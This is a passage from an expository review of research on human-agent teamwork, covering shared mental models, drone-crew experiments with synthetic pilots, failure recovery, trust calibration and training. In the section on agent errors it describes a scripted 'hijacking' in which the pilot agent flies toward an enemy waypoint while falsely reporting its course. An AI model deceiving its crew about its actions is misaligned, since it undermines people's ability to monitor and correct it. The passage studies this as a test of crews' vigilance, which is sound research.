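Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, extended the analysis to 128 studies and found slightly lower correlations, 0.35 with performance and 0.38 with teamwork behaviour. In the 2010 analysis, transactive memory and related kinds of cognition predicted performance better than similar or accurate mental models did (0.44 against 0.32), but in 2017 they predicted it less well (0.29 against 0.39). This reversal makes it hard to say which of them a crew of three specialists needs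 more. The new estimates are also less precise than they look, because the 0.35 rests on results from 7,775 teams but the database contains only 4,943, so some teams must count more than once.

A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that team cognition matters most when a team has few other supports for its performance, such as good leadership or a helpful structure. The drone crews have a fixed three-step procedure for every target, so they may manage with fairly different mental models.

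These correlations don't establish that similar models cause good teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think the influence runs both ways. People who work together repeatedly come to organise their knowledge in compatible ways, which then guides how they work together.

### The interactive alternative

Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran set out the theory of interactive team cognition in 2013. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a short later statement of the theory, describes team cognition as an activity that researchers need to measure at the team level. Cooke and colleagues argue that a team's effectiveness is tied more directly to interaction than to knowledge. A crew may have all the knowledge it needs, held by the right members, and still fail at KEL because the pilot gets the altitude limits too late.

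The two theories lead to different expectations when an agent replaces the pilot. If teamwork depends on shared models, the crew will struggle when the agent and the people have different or mistaken ideas about the task and one another. The remedy is to teach the navigator how the agent works and give the agent a model of the navigator's job. As their models become more alike, the crew should need fewer messages. If teamwork depends on interaction, an agent with perfect knowledge will still slow the crew down when it sends information at the wrong time, while an agent that knows much less could do well if it exchanged the right messages promptly.

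The results from the trained pilot's crews and the synthetic pilot's crews don't clearly favour one theory over the other. With the trained pilot, the best results came with a script of well-timed questions, which seems to support the interactive theory. But whoever wrote the script had to know what each crew member needs and when, which is the knowledge that Stout and colleagues want teammates to share. The synthetic pilot represented little of its teammates' work and seldom told them anything, so both theories predict delays at the target.

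The two theories have a lot in common in practice. Under both, a good teammate sends information before anyone asks for it. Mathieu and colleagues found that similar models helped only through better teamwork, which also fits the interactive theory if that theory gives knowledge some role. The National Academies committee counts communication and coordination, as well as shared knowledge, as part of team cognition.

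The two camps disagree more sharply over what to measure. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) points out that similar mental models are not evidence that a team used them, and that messages are evidence of team cognition only if they carry task-relevant information that someone takes up. By that standard, the drone crews' determinism scores measure communication rather than cognition, because they don't account for message content.

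### Turning ratings into networks

Researchers often measure mental models by asking each team member to rate how closely pairs of task terms are related. A program called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network, with the terms as points and the most important relationships as links. It drops the direct link between two terms if an indirect route connects them through other terms and each pair along that route was rated as more closely related.

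Here are invented ratings from a pilot and a photographer for four terms, from 1 (unrelated) to 6 (highly related). The ratings in bold remain as links.

| Pair | Pilot | Photographer |
|---|---|---|
| altitude – airspeed | **6** | **3** |
| altitude – target | **4** | 4 |
| target – zoom | **3** | **5** |
| altitude – zoom | 2 | **6** |
| airspeed – target | 3 | 2 |
| airspeed – zoom | 1 | 2 |

The pilot and the photographer both rated altitude and target at 4, but only the pilot's network keeps the direct link between them. The photographer rated altitude and zoom at 6 and zoom and target at 5, so both steps of the route through zoom are stronger than the direct link. For the photographer, altitude matters to the target because it affects the zoom.

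Together, the two networks contain four different links and share two of them, altitude–airspeed and target–zoom, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. A crew's score is the average over its three pairs of members. If the navigator's network were identical to the pilot's, the pairs would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.67.

Accuracy uses the same calculation but compares each person's network with a reference network, which the drone researchers derived from successful people and crews in earlier experiments. Three people who share the same misconception have a similarity of 1, however inaccurate their networks are.

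### The drone crews' ratings

Cooke and colleagues used this method in their experiment with the supposed computer pilot. After the first and last missions, every crew member rated all pairs of 11 terms: altitude, focus, zoom, effective radius, entry to a restricted zone, target, airspeed, shutter speed, fuel, mission time and photo. Neither similarity nor accuracy differed significantly between crews told that the pilot was a computer and crews told that it was a remote person. Neither measure changed significantly with practice, and any change did not depend on what the researchers had told the crew.

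This is a weak test of whether people form different models when they think a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues discovered afterwards that they had included one term twice and left another out, so they dropped every pair involving either. That would leave nine usable terms and 36 of the planned 55 pairs. Each group had only ten crews. The pilot's ratings also enter two of the three comparisons in every crew, but the pilot did not hear the story about a computer.

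More importantly, the terms were wrong for this question. Believing that the pilot is a program should affect what a photographer expects the pilot to understand, remember or volunteer, but it gives the photographer no reason to change their mind about how altitude relates to zoom. The researchers also measured knowledge of teamwork, which might have captured some of these expectations, but they left it out of their results because of problems with data collection.

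The similarity of crew members' knowledge did not change with practice, although mission scores in the same experiment rose sharply after the first mission. That fits the view that crews improve through better interaction rather than more similar knowledge. However, in the earlier comparison of voice and chat crews, which used the same 11 terms, both similarity (p = 0.011) and people's knowledge of the task from their teammates' point of view (p = 0.009) rose with practice. In another earlier study, *Comparing and validating measures of team knowledge*, ratings of this kind predicted team performance, and the better teams knew more about the task from one another's perspective.

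Experiments of this size are likely to produce inconsistent results. If the true correlation between similarity and mission score is 0.25, an experiment with 20 crews will detect it less than one time in five. The ratings also capture mostly fixed knowledge. Two people who agree that altitude and zoom are closely related may still disagree about who should speak first when the aircraft is too low.

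None of these crews included a real agent. Cooke and colleagues collected knowledge measures from the crews that flew with the synthetic pilot, but they left the results out of their 2016 report.

### Three things a mixed crew might share

It isn't obvious how to apply this method to a program like the synthetic pilot, which couldn't fill in a questionnaire. Researchers could instead compare the navigator's ratings with the pilot's rules and memory, but its designers wrote those, so the comparison would partly be between the navigator and the designers. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it unclear how shared models form in mixed teams, how they differ from those in human teams, and how researchers should quantify them. Part of the difficulty is that "shared" can refer to the human's model of the agent, the agent's model of the human,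 or the agreement between what the two believe about the task.

The human's model of the agent should help the human predict what it will do. A navigator who flies with the synthetic pilot should know that it can't work the controls while reading and that it loses track of limits spread over several messages. The agent doesn't need to know these things about itself, so the human's model should be judged by its accuracy rather than its similarity to the agent's. The National Academies committee doubts that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI working alone unless the people can understand and predict what the AI does.

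Eastern Airlines Flight 401 crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972 after its crew, preoccupied with a faulty landing gear indicator light, didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. Stout and colleagues describe the crash as a failure of situational awareness. The crew members may well have shared the same mental model of the autopilot, but that model didn't match the autopilot's actual state.

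The agent's model of the human should help it predict what the human will do or need. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposed a way to build such models into agents. The synthetic pilot had almost no model of its human teammates.

Similarity is the right thing to measure only when researchers want to know whether the navigator and the agent agree. If the navigator means a ceiling of 4,000 feet for KEL and the agent has stored it for the next waypoint, the two disagree, and researchers could detect this by comparing the agent's memory with the navigator's answer. Agreement isn't always necessary, because a navigator who realises that the agent has misfiled the ceiling can correct the error. If the navigator assumes that they agree, the aircraft will climb too high. The outcome of the disagreement therefore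 depends on the navigator's model of the agent.

How much of each a team needs also depends on its structure. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, expect people to stay in charge of safety-critical decisions for legal, ethical and other reasons, with agents supporting them. The person in charge then has to predict what the agents will do, and the agents have to know what that person is trying to decide, but neither needs to know how to do the other's job.

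### Theory of mind and theory of behaviour

An agent might work well with a person while having only a fairly shallow model of them. The National Academies committee distinguishes a theory of mind, which people use to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, from a theory of behaviour, which links a partner's actions to the context. The committee credits animals with only a theory of behaviour, yet people and animals work together well.

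A synthetic pilot with a theory of behaviour might learn that a photographer asks for more height before most targets, and start climbing early. On a routine mission, that could be nearly as good as understanding why the photographer asks. The difference matters when someone has a false belief. Suppose the pilot has announced a climb to 3,200 feet, but the photographer hasn't opened the message and is preparing the camera for 2,500, while behaving normally. A pilot with a theory of mind would infer that the photographer still thinks the aircraft is low, and would repeat the message. A simple rule to repeat unread messages would also work, but only because its author had foreseen this mistake.

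The committee was unsure how much a theory of mind contributes to good teamwork, and it listed the limits of agents with only a theory of behaviour as a knowledge gap. It suspected that work to give AI social intelligence, such as the US military's ASIST programme, was producing something closer to a theory of behaviour. In 2022 it also thought it was probably too optimistic to aim for the very deep model of teammates needed to coordinate like a top basketball team.

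### Transparency and the evidence for cause and effect

Transparency means an agent makes clear what it is doing and why. The National Academies report describes it as one of three principles that NASA researchers proposed for human-autonomy teams. The others are two-way communication about goals and reasons, and an interface that lets the operator change how the team divides the work.

For the synthetic pilot, a transparent message might be "Climbing to 3,200 for KEL, because the photographer needs more than 3,000." The first half saves the photographer from having to ask, and the second lets both people check that the agent has attached the request to the right waypoint. This transparency improves the human's model of the agent but does not directly improve the agent's model of the human. Each explanation is also one more message for a busy crew to open and read.

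To test whether better models cause better coordination, researchers have to change the models and observe the effect on the team. One project did this with agents that could ask teammates to take over tasks. In a pilot study with all-agent teams, these requests improved performance, provided that the agents had accurate information about one another's skills. This is fairly direct evidence that accurate models help, at least among programs that act on whatever their models contain.

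In the main experiment, people worked with agents that either did or did not explain their requests and their responses to requests. The explanations gave people more accurate mental models but did not improve team performance.

That could mean that accurate models don't matter much, or that the time people spent reading explanations cancelled out the benefit. But even if the theory is right, an experiment of ordinary size would probably produce a null result. Suppose explanations improve the accuracy of people's models by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.34 between accuracy and performance in human teams is causal. Performance would then rise by about 0.17 standard deviations. An experiment would need around 540 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, while the drone experiments had ten. Measuring coordination might be more sensitive, since in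 human teams the models seem to affect performance through teamwork.

There is some evidence that explanations improve people's models of an agent, but little evidence that better-matched models make a mixed team coordinate better. In October 2026, Josten was still calling for studies of team cognition at sea that follow teams over time and test interventions in real operations.

Researchers can make the effect easier to detect by setting the mental models directly instead of relying on explanations to improve them, because a badly wrong model is a much bigger change than a few explanations are likely to produce. The dissertation *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* does this by varying how correct the task models are and how complete the team models are. This also separates the effect of being wrong about the task from the effect of knowing too little about one's teammates.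 But the harm done by a wrong model may not reliably predict how much a team would gain from improving one that is already fairly good.

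## Failures, trust and training in mixed crews

A photographer who misunderstands how the agent works can still get through a routine mission, because the crew follows the same three steps at every target. The misunderstanding matters more when a failure forces the crew to leave that routine. Cooke's group studied how crews cope with failures by running Wizard of Oz experiments in which the scripted pilot failed at scheduled times. The group distinguishes automation failures, which are faults in equipment or displays, from autonomy failures, in which the agent itself behaves wrongly.

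For most failures, experimenters count a crew as having recovered if it photographs the affected target within a time limit, usually about 420 seconds. This limit is about twice the time a crew can spare for each target, so it may sometimes be sensible to move on without the photograph. Experimenters count that as a failure to recover, even if the crew fully understood the problem.

### Faults in the equipment

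In one of the simpler faults that Johnson and colleagues describe, the photographer's screen stops showing flight data such as the next waypoint, the distance to it and the bearing. The photographer sees this at once, but the other two don't, because their screens still work. The photographer has to tell them what is missing, and one of them has to type out the figures, which nobody sends in normal flight. One reply isn't enough, because the distance is soon out of date.

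A pilot who loses the altitude and airspeed readings needs them from the photographer, whose screen shows both. On the way to KEL, the photographer would have to write something like "You are at 2,500, speed 200", wait for the pilot to climb, and then send a new reading. The scripted pilot asks for the figures, so its teammates don't have to detect the fault. The crew can still lose time if the navigator and the photographer each wait for the other to reply.

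The one-way communication cut is harder. The photographer can't message the pilot but still receives the pilot's messages. In the earlier all-human chat experiment, crews mostly missed faults of this kind. Johnson and colleagues made this one easier to notice by showing the photographer an error message at every attempt. The pilot can't tell that the photographer has made a request, so the navigator has to relay it. A photographer who keeps retrying the broken link will run out of time.

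Crews in that experiment recovered from fewer automation failures in the fourth mission, which included the communication cut, than in the second. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the growing complexity of the faults. In the last mission, all six of the crew's screens went dark one after another and then came back. Each person could see their own screens fail, but the crew had to realise that everyone had the same problem and settle the camera and flight settings early.

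### Errors by the agent

A repeated question is the easiest agent error to notice. For example, the navigator sends the limits for KEL, but the synthetic pilot asks for them, then asks again after the navigator resends them. The crew overcomes this failure by resending the correct information until the pilot understands. A crew member who assumes the pilot has broken down may give up too early.

Repeating a message worked here because the researchers scripted it to. The ACT-R pilot applied the same rules every time, so a sentence that confused it once would probably have confused it again, and rewording it would have been a better response. The crews' experience with repeating themselves may therefore not apply to other agents.

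The error is harder to catch when the pilot sets the wrong altitude or airspeed without asking anything. The photographer has to notice that the aircraft isn't at the agreed height and send the right figure again. In another version, the pilot leaves for the next waypoint before the photographer has a picture, and someone has to order it back. The photographer will probably notice first, but the navigator may think the target is finished unless the photographer says otherwise.

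In the hijacking, the pilot flies toward an enemy waypoint while reporting that it is on its way to the correct one. Talking to the pilot doesn't help, because its messages are false. The navigator can compare the aircraft's course with the map, and the photographer's screen also shows waypoint and course data. One of them has to trust the display over the pilot's messages and then alert "Intel", a message channel outside the crew.

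### Twenty-two crews over ten missions

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues report on 22 crews that each flew ten missions with a scripted pilot, in two sessions a week or two apart. The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine had one automation failure and one autonomy failure, and the hijacking came late in the tenth. Crews recovered from 65% of automation failures and 64% of autonomy failures, but only nine of the 22 crews (41%) dealt with the hijacking.

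Crews' mission scores, target efficiency and process ratings all rose over the ten missions, and they overcame more of the automation failures. However, they overcame fewer autonomy failures as time went on. The schedule Lematta gives suggests this was because the later missions had more errors that are hard to notice. The pilot set wrong values in missions 4, 8 and 10, while the repeated question, which is hard to miss, came only in missions 2 and 6. Crews may also have lost patience with the pilot.

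Crews responded poorly to the hijacking even though, during training, the experimenters had pointed out the enemy waypoint to the navigator and explained that the crew should alert Intel if the aircraft headed there. That warning was at least a week old when the hijacking happened. The tenth mission also had more targets than the others, and reporting to Intel ended the mission, which may have discouraged anyone who was unsure. With only 22 attempts, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths.

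A likely reason crews did worse on the hijacking than on the other agent errors is that nothing prompted them to look. No screen goes blank, the pilot doesn't ask a strange question, and its messages describe the flight that everyone expects. Lack of practice probably isn't the main reason, since crews did worse on the other errors later on. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) describes a low-performing crew that recovered from the display fault in the last mission but not from either of the pilot's failures. The navigator took no part during the ordinary autonomy failure, and the photographer may not have known about the hijacking.

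Recovery rates also don't measure how quickly crews recover. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues treat resilience as the process by which a team maintains performance during unexpected events. They timed how long crews took to find a new way to coordinate and how long they took to carry it out. By these measures, crews were more resilient to automation failures than to autonomy failures.

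Demir and colleagues suggest that automation failures were more explicit, that the agent's odd behaviour took longer to identify, and that people may have trusted the agent too much and themselves too little. The first two explanations fit the design of the failures. The third is plausible for the hijacking, but response times can't distinguish a navigator who trusts the pilot from one who is busy with the route. To tell them apart, the experimenters would have had to ask people what they believed during the failure.

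Harrison and others looked at what the more successful crews did differently. Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, compared pushes and pulls per minute in high-, medium- and low-performing crews from the ten-mission experiment:

| | Routine flying | Automation failures | Autonomy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, high-performing crews | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
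| Pushes, low-performing crews | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulls, high-performing crews | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulls, low-performing crews | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The high-performing crews raised both rates more when the agent failed than when a display failed, whereas the low-performing crews responded to both kinds of failure in much the same way. Harrison and colleagues had expected the high-performing crews to ask for less information as failures became more complex, but those crews asked for more. This is further evidence against treating questions as a sign of poor teamwork.

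But the comparison is partly circular. The crews were grouped by three scores, including the number of failures overcome, and a crew overcomes a comprehension error by repeatedly sending the pilot the same information. The counts also include the pilot's messages, so a script that makes the pilot repeat a question adds to the pulls.

The grouping left out two crews. McNeese and colleagues explain that these crews performed well but overcame few failures, as one would expect if they abandoned broken targets to save time. Lematta, who used the same groups, instead attributes the exclusions to measurement error for one crew and extremely poor performance for the other. If McNeese and colleagues are right, excluding the two crews made recovery look more closely tied to performance than it was.

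The more recent *A Framework Considering the Cross-Effects of Human and AI Collaboration* (2025) takes a wider view of what a crew may have to recover from, listing unpredictable situations and communication between people and AI alongside technology failures. In the drone crew, technical faults and communication problems are hard to separate, because when the synthetic pilot misreads a message, the error is both.

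### Trust and calibrated trust

Johnson and colleagues follow Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the agent is. People who trust an agent too much stop checking it and miss its failures, while those who trust it too little create extra work for themselves or stop using it.

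Suppose the pilot sets the right altitude at nine targets out of ten. A quick look at the altitude display before each photograph is then about the right amount of checking. A photographer who never checks will miss the error at the tenth target, and one who sends every request three times will waste effort at the other nine. The right level of trust also depends on the task. The photographer may have good reason to trust the same pilot a lot to hold an altitude but very little to recognise a misspelled waypoint, and has no reason to trust a hijacked pilot's report of its course.

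After the fourth and tenth missions of the ten-mission experiment, McNeese and colleagues gave the navigators and photographers a 25-item questionnaire. They concluded that low-performing crews trusted the agent less than medium- and high-performing crews did, and that trust in the agent fell over time in all three groups. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) repeats both conclusions.

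The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall trust (p = 0.715), though they answered some questions differently. Only one of the reported differences concerned the agent, and it was on a question about whether people would tell the synthetic pilot about their own mistakes. That is an odd way to measure trust in the agent, because the program does little with this information. The low-performing crews averaged 3.31, the medium ones 4.35 and the high ones 3.79, and only the difference between low and medium was significant. With 25 questions and three pairs of groups, about four of the 75 possible comparisons would reach significance by chance.

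The 2019 paper also labels its scale inconsistently, describing 5 as "strongly disagree" in one place and "strongly agree" in another. Demir and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment in 2021, give only "strongly disagree". The conclusions require 5 to mean agreement. It probably does, because otherwise the ratings would mean that people were more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine than to each other, and had less desire to monitor it.

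The clearer differences were in trust between the two humans. People in low-performing crews averaged 4.00 when asked whether they wished they had a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate, while those in high-performing crews averaged 2.50. Distrust may hurt a crew's performance, or poor performance may cause distrust, as when a navigator keeps sending limits late and the photographer wants to watch them. McNeese and colleagues write at one point that low trust causes performance problems, but they also ask whether it might be the other way round. People answered the questionnaire after flying, so the results can't show which caused the other.

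The fall in trust over time is more believable. Trust in the agent dropped from 4.09 to 3.54 on the five-point scale between the sessions. It probably should have dropped, since the pilot had made a planned error in every mission from the second onward and had just tried to fly the aircraft into enemy territory. High-performing crews also enjoyed working with the agent less in the second session. According to Demir and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Grimm and others found that trust and reliance declined in high-performing crews but stayed fairly constant in low-performing ones. If so, the better crews adjusted their trust to the evidence, which is a reason not to treat high trust as a goal in itself.

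Demir and colleagues then tested whether trust was linked to recovery. Trust in the pilot explained 12% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures but had no reliable link with recovery from automation failures. This difference is plausible because a crew facing an autonomy failure has to decide whether the pilot is worth more effort. But the result was only just significant, and the analysis treated about 84 sets of answers from 22 crews as independent. A test that accounted for this would probably not find a significant link. One of the recurrence measures also correlated positively with trust but negatively with recovery from autonomy failures, so whatever builds trust in a pilot may not help a crew correct it.

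In a crew of two humans and an AI pilot, the humans can turn to each other when they lose confidence in the AI. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, found that under degraded conditions, trust and information pushing increased between the two humans but decreased between the humans and the AI pilot. This reaction is understandable and may help when a display is broken, but it is a bad response when the pilot has misunderstood a message, because the pilot then needs the information that people are sending less often.

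McNeese and colleagues cite work by de Visser and others in which human-like cues lowered people's initial expectation that automation would be flawless and made trust more likely to recover after a violation. The drone experiments measured trust as failures accumulated but did not vary what the pilot did after a mistake. Further experiments could usefully test whether saying "I misread your last message, now climbing to 3,200" restores more trust than climbing silently.

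Questionnaires may not be enough to measure team trust. *Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study*, an Army study of crews operating a simulated robotic ground vehicle, found that neither self-reports nor ratings of team performance fully captured it. If researchers recorded where people looked in the drone simulator, they could also count how often the photographer checks the altitude after the pilot has confirmed it.

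### Training for timing or for trust

Johnson and colleagues describe a comparison of the three most effective and three least effective crews in the ten-mission experiment. Recovering from automation failures seemed to require moving information quickly between consoles, while recovering from autonomy failures seemed to require persistence with the pilot. Six crews from the extremes are weak evidence for a theory, but the comparison led to two clear predictions about training. Training people to share information in good time should help when equipment fails, and training them to expect mistakes from the agent should help when the agent fails.

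To test this, the researchers trained 30 new crews, ten with each of three methods. Every crew had a slide presentation and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five missions with a scripted pilot. The first mission had no failures, and the other four had two each. Control training covered the basic jobs and the three-step procedure.

During the practice mission in coordination training, the pilot waited 20 seconds before sending or requesting information about a target, such as the navigator's limits for KEL, instead of the 60 seconds it waited in the other groups. It also followed up sooner if nobody answered. This was meant to help people pick up the faster rhythm through entrainment and keep it after the pilot returned to its normal script. The slides also explained what information each teammate had and encouraged people to share the essentials.

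In calibration training, the slides described the agent as "still in development", warned that it made mistakes, and told participants to be persistent. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted participants to resend the message because the agent might be malfunctioning.

The table gives the p-values for the main results. For the two trust measures, the overall test is for a difference among the three groups in how trust changed between the first and last missions, and the comparisons are for the last mission.

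| Measure | Overall test | Coordination against control | Calibration against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | 0.853 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | 0.036 | Higher (0.024) | No reported improvement |
| Target processing efficiency | 0.041 | Higher (0.007) | No reliable difference (0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | 0.016 | Higher (0.030) | No reliable difference (0.517) |
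| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" | 0.005 | No reliable difference (0.164) | Higher (0.002) |
| Longer trust questionnaire | 0.214 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Coordination training helped crews handle the agent's failures but not the equipment failures it was meant for. Johnson and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because the practice mission drilled the usual exchange of limits, altitude and feedback. An automation failure forces the crew to depart from that exchange, for example by sending the photographer's requests through the navigator, and the trained crews had no more experience of doing so than the control group did. The training helped with comprehension errors because the pilot's script works well when crews send the usual information promptly and repeatedly.

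The higher anticipation ratio seems to reflect crews pushing more information, not merely asking fewer questions. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions*, report that crews with coordination training pushed information more often than the other two groups, while all three pulled it equally often. But the extra pushing appeared to fade over the missions, which makes it harder to say that one practice session had a lasting effect.

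It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the pilot's example, because people in the coordination group had read slides that encouraged them to share information. That advice alone might have made them push more information. An experiment that gave some crews only the slides and others only the faster pilot would separate the two effects. Johnson and colleagues favour entrainment as the explanation. This would be the more useful result, since a designer could then improve a crew by changing a timer in the agent.

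### What the trust result means

Crews with calibration training agreed about as strongly with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission as after the first, while agreement fell in the other groups. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the training prepared people for failures, so each failure damaged their trust less. The longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence didn't show the same pattern. People could plausibly remain willing to rely on a pilot while rating its abilities lower, but a result that appears on one question and not on eight related ones needs to be replicated.

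Steady trust isn't necessarily well calibrated. The hijacking happened in the last mission, so the calibration group reported the most trust in a pilot that had just deceived them. To show that this trust was well calibrated, the researchers would need to compare it with the pilot's reliability, or show that people in this group checked the pilot more carefully when it was likely to be wrong. The calibration group's crews did not recover from more autonomy failures than the control crews. The coordination group did, and it trusted the pilot less than the calibration group did.

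Trust may have had little chance to affect performance in this task. As Johnson and colleagues point out, only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so a navigator who stopped trusting the pilot could either keep sending messages or give up. Calibrated trust should matter more where people have an alternative, such as taking the controls. The crew came closest to having one in the hijacking, when they could report the pilot to Intel, but the analysis pooled that failure with the two comprehension errors.

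### Ten crews in each group

Johnson and colleagues calculated that nine crews per group would be enough, but this appears to apply to a test of whether the groups changed differently over the five missions. For a simple comparison between two groups of ten crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The results therefore don't rule out a moderate benefit of calibration training for performance, or of coordination training for equipment failures.

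Conversely, some of the positive results may be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues did not correct their pairwise comparisons for the number of tests, but with exactly three groups, comparing pairs only after a significant overall test keeps the risk of a false positive at about 5% for each measure. However, there were six measures, and a strict correction for that number would require an overall p-value below about 0.008. Only the result for the single trust question meets that standard.

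The effects are still unlikely to all be false, since four of the six overall tests were significant and fewer than one would be expected by chance. The efficiency result is less secure than its p-value of 0.007 suggests, because the test appears to treat more than 900 target scores from 30 crews as independent. The best-supported conclusion is that coordination training changed how people communicated, at least for a while. The evidence for improved recovery comes from three autonomy failures per crew and should be tested in a larger experiment.

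Such an experiment could also include perturbation training, which already has some support in all-human teams. Trainers disrupt a crew's usual coordination during practice so that it has to find other ways to exchange information. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested this method in 2010 and found that it helped crews in new conditions similar to the automation failures here. Johnson and colleagues left it out because they wanted to train people mainly through the agent's behaviour, but the two approaches are compatible. The scripted pilot could stop receiving the photographer's messages for part of the practice mission, so that the crew learns to use the navigator as a relay before a failure requires it.

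## Learning agents and language models as team members

The pilots in the failure experiments followed fixed scripts, and the ACT-R pilot followed rules that its designers wrote by hand. Newer agents learn their behaviour from practice or from large amounts of text. Whether they are better teammates depends on which of the ACT-R pilot's weaknesses they avoid. That pilot needed well-formed sentences, kept little track of what its teammates needed, and seldom volunteered information when it was useful. Better language comprehension would not necessarily fix the last two problems.

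### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) trained an agent this way for NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players handle emergencies in a fictional city. One player runs the police, one the fire service and one the hazardous-materials team, and each has three resources to send out, such as a squad car or an ambulance. Many events need help from several players, sometimes in a particular order. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck.

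At each step of training, the agent received a 50-by-50 grid of numbers showing where the events and resources were. It chose a destination for each resource, and its reward depended on how much closer that resource had moved to an event that needed it. Training ran for 200,000 iterations, with a single model playing all three roles. The agent's possible actions did not include sending chat messages, so it could not learn to warn a teammate.

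For a synthetic drone pilot to learn to announce its climbs, its designer would have to let it send messages during training. The reward would have to depend on the crew's photographs, because a reward for accurate flying would not encourage the pilot to send messages. The pilot would also need practice partners who respond to announcements roughly as people do.

McNeese and colleagues recruited 60 people online and compared ten teams of each kind over five rounds of five minutes:

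| Team | Team score | Perceived team cognition (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | Lowest | 74.8 |
| Two humans and one agent | About double the all-human score | 43.8 |
| One human and two agents | About the same as with one agent | 43.0 |
| Three agents | Highest, with mixed teams about 17% lower | No human members to ask |

The mixed teams clearly scored higher than the all-human ones, but they may not have coordinated better. The score rewards speed, since each event is timed until the last correct resource arrives, and a program can dispatch a truck the moment an event appears. The people had read a training page, watched some short clips and then played for 25 minutes in total. An experienced human dispatcher might have raised a team's score as much as the agent did. The drone experiment included a trained pilot for this kind of comparison, but the NeoCITIES experiment had no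 equivalent.

Oddly, a second agent added nothing. McNeese and colleagues suggest that people followed the agent's lead, and that a silent teammate made them pay more attention to the map. Alternatively, the hazardous-materials job may have been the bottleneck. The agent held that job in both kinds of mixed team, and the second agent took over the fire service, where there may have been less to gain. The researchers say that the roles carried equal responsibility, but they didn't rotate the agent through them.

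Players also got much of their information from the displays. Each event card listed the resources the event needed and showed which had arrived, and the map showed where everything was, so the police player could see that a chemical truck was on its way without being told. Members of the drone crew have to get much of what they need from one another. NeoCITIES is good evidence that a silent agent can fit into a team when everyone can see what they need on a screen, but it doesn't test whether a learning agent would do better than the ACT-R pilot when teammates can't get that information from a screen.

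### The survey that seemed not to matter

In McNeese and colleagues' analysis, the three parts of the survey on perceived team cognition together explained 94% of the variation in team scores. All three had negative coefficients, so teams that reported more shared understanding scored lower. This differs slightly from the paper's conclusion that perceived team cognition did not predict performance.

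This is probably because the analysis pooled all 30 teams that had human members. The all-human teams gave high ratings and had low scores, so the ratings mostly reflected whether a team had an agent. Comparing teams of the same kind, such as the ten all-human teams, would show more clearly whether perceived team cognition helps.

The survey also put the agent at a disadvantage. One item was whether teammates consistently showed good listening skills, and a program that can't chat will score badly on that even if it dispatches trucks well. Ratings fell by about 41% when one agent joined. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 58%, which is roughly the share of the original rating that remained. The fall matters if people have to choose whether to keep working with an agent, but it is weak evidence that the mixed teams understood their task less well.

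### Practice with people

The NeoCITIES agent practised without human partners, which McNeese and colleagues list among the experiment's limits. An agent that trains with copies of itself, known as self-play, can come to rely on its partner doing exactly what it would do. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on this problem, including work on a two-player kitchen task. Agents that had practised with models of human behaviour coordinated better with people than agents trained by self-play. They also did better with people than the models themselves did.

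This kind of fit is also possible without learning. Nalepka and colleagues also describe a game in which two players herd scattering targets into a circle. They built an artificial partner from equations that describe how people move in the game. Novices who played with it did about as well as those who played with a human expert, and 63% of them thought it was human. These pairs fell into the same shared rhythms as human pairs.

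In the herding game, each player can see what the other is doing and adjust at once. Members of the drone crew have much less information about each other. A photographer can watch the altitude change, but can't see whether the pilot has read a request or misunderstood it.

### Advisers that inferred what people knew

DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) worked on the problem of knowing who needs what. Its agents advised human teams but did none of the physical work. The researchers built a series of testbeds in the video game Minecraft, and *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes the third study's testbed as the best documented.

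In that study, three people search a partly collapsed building for victims. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains how the roles depend on one another. Only the medic can identify a victim's injuries, which determine where the team must take them. Only the engineer can clear rubble, and the engineer also knows which rooms are likely to trap people. The transporter moves fastest and can detect from a distance whether a room contains a victim. The players talk aloud and can leave marker blocks for one another.

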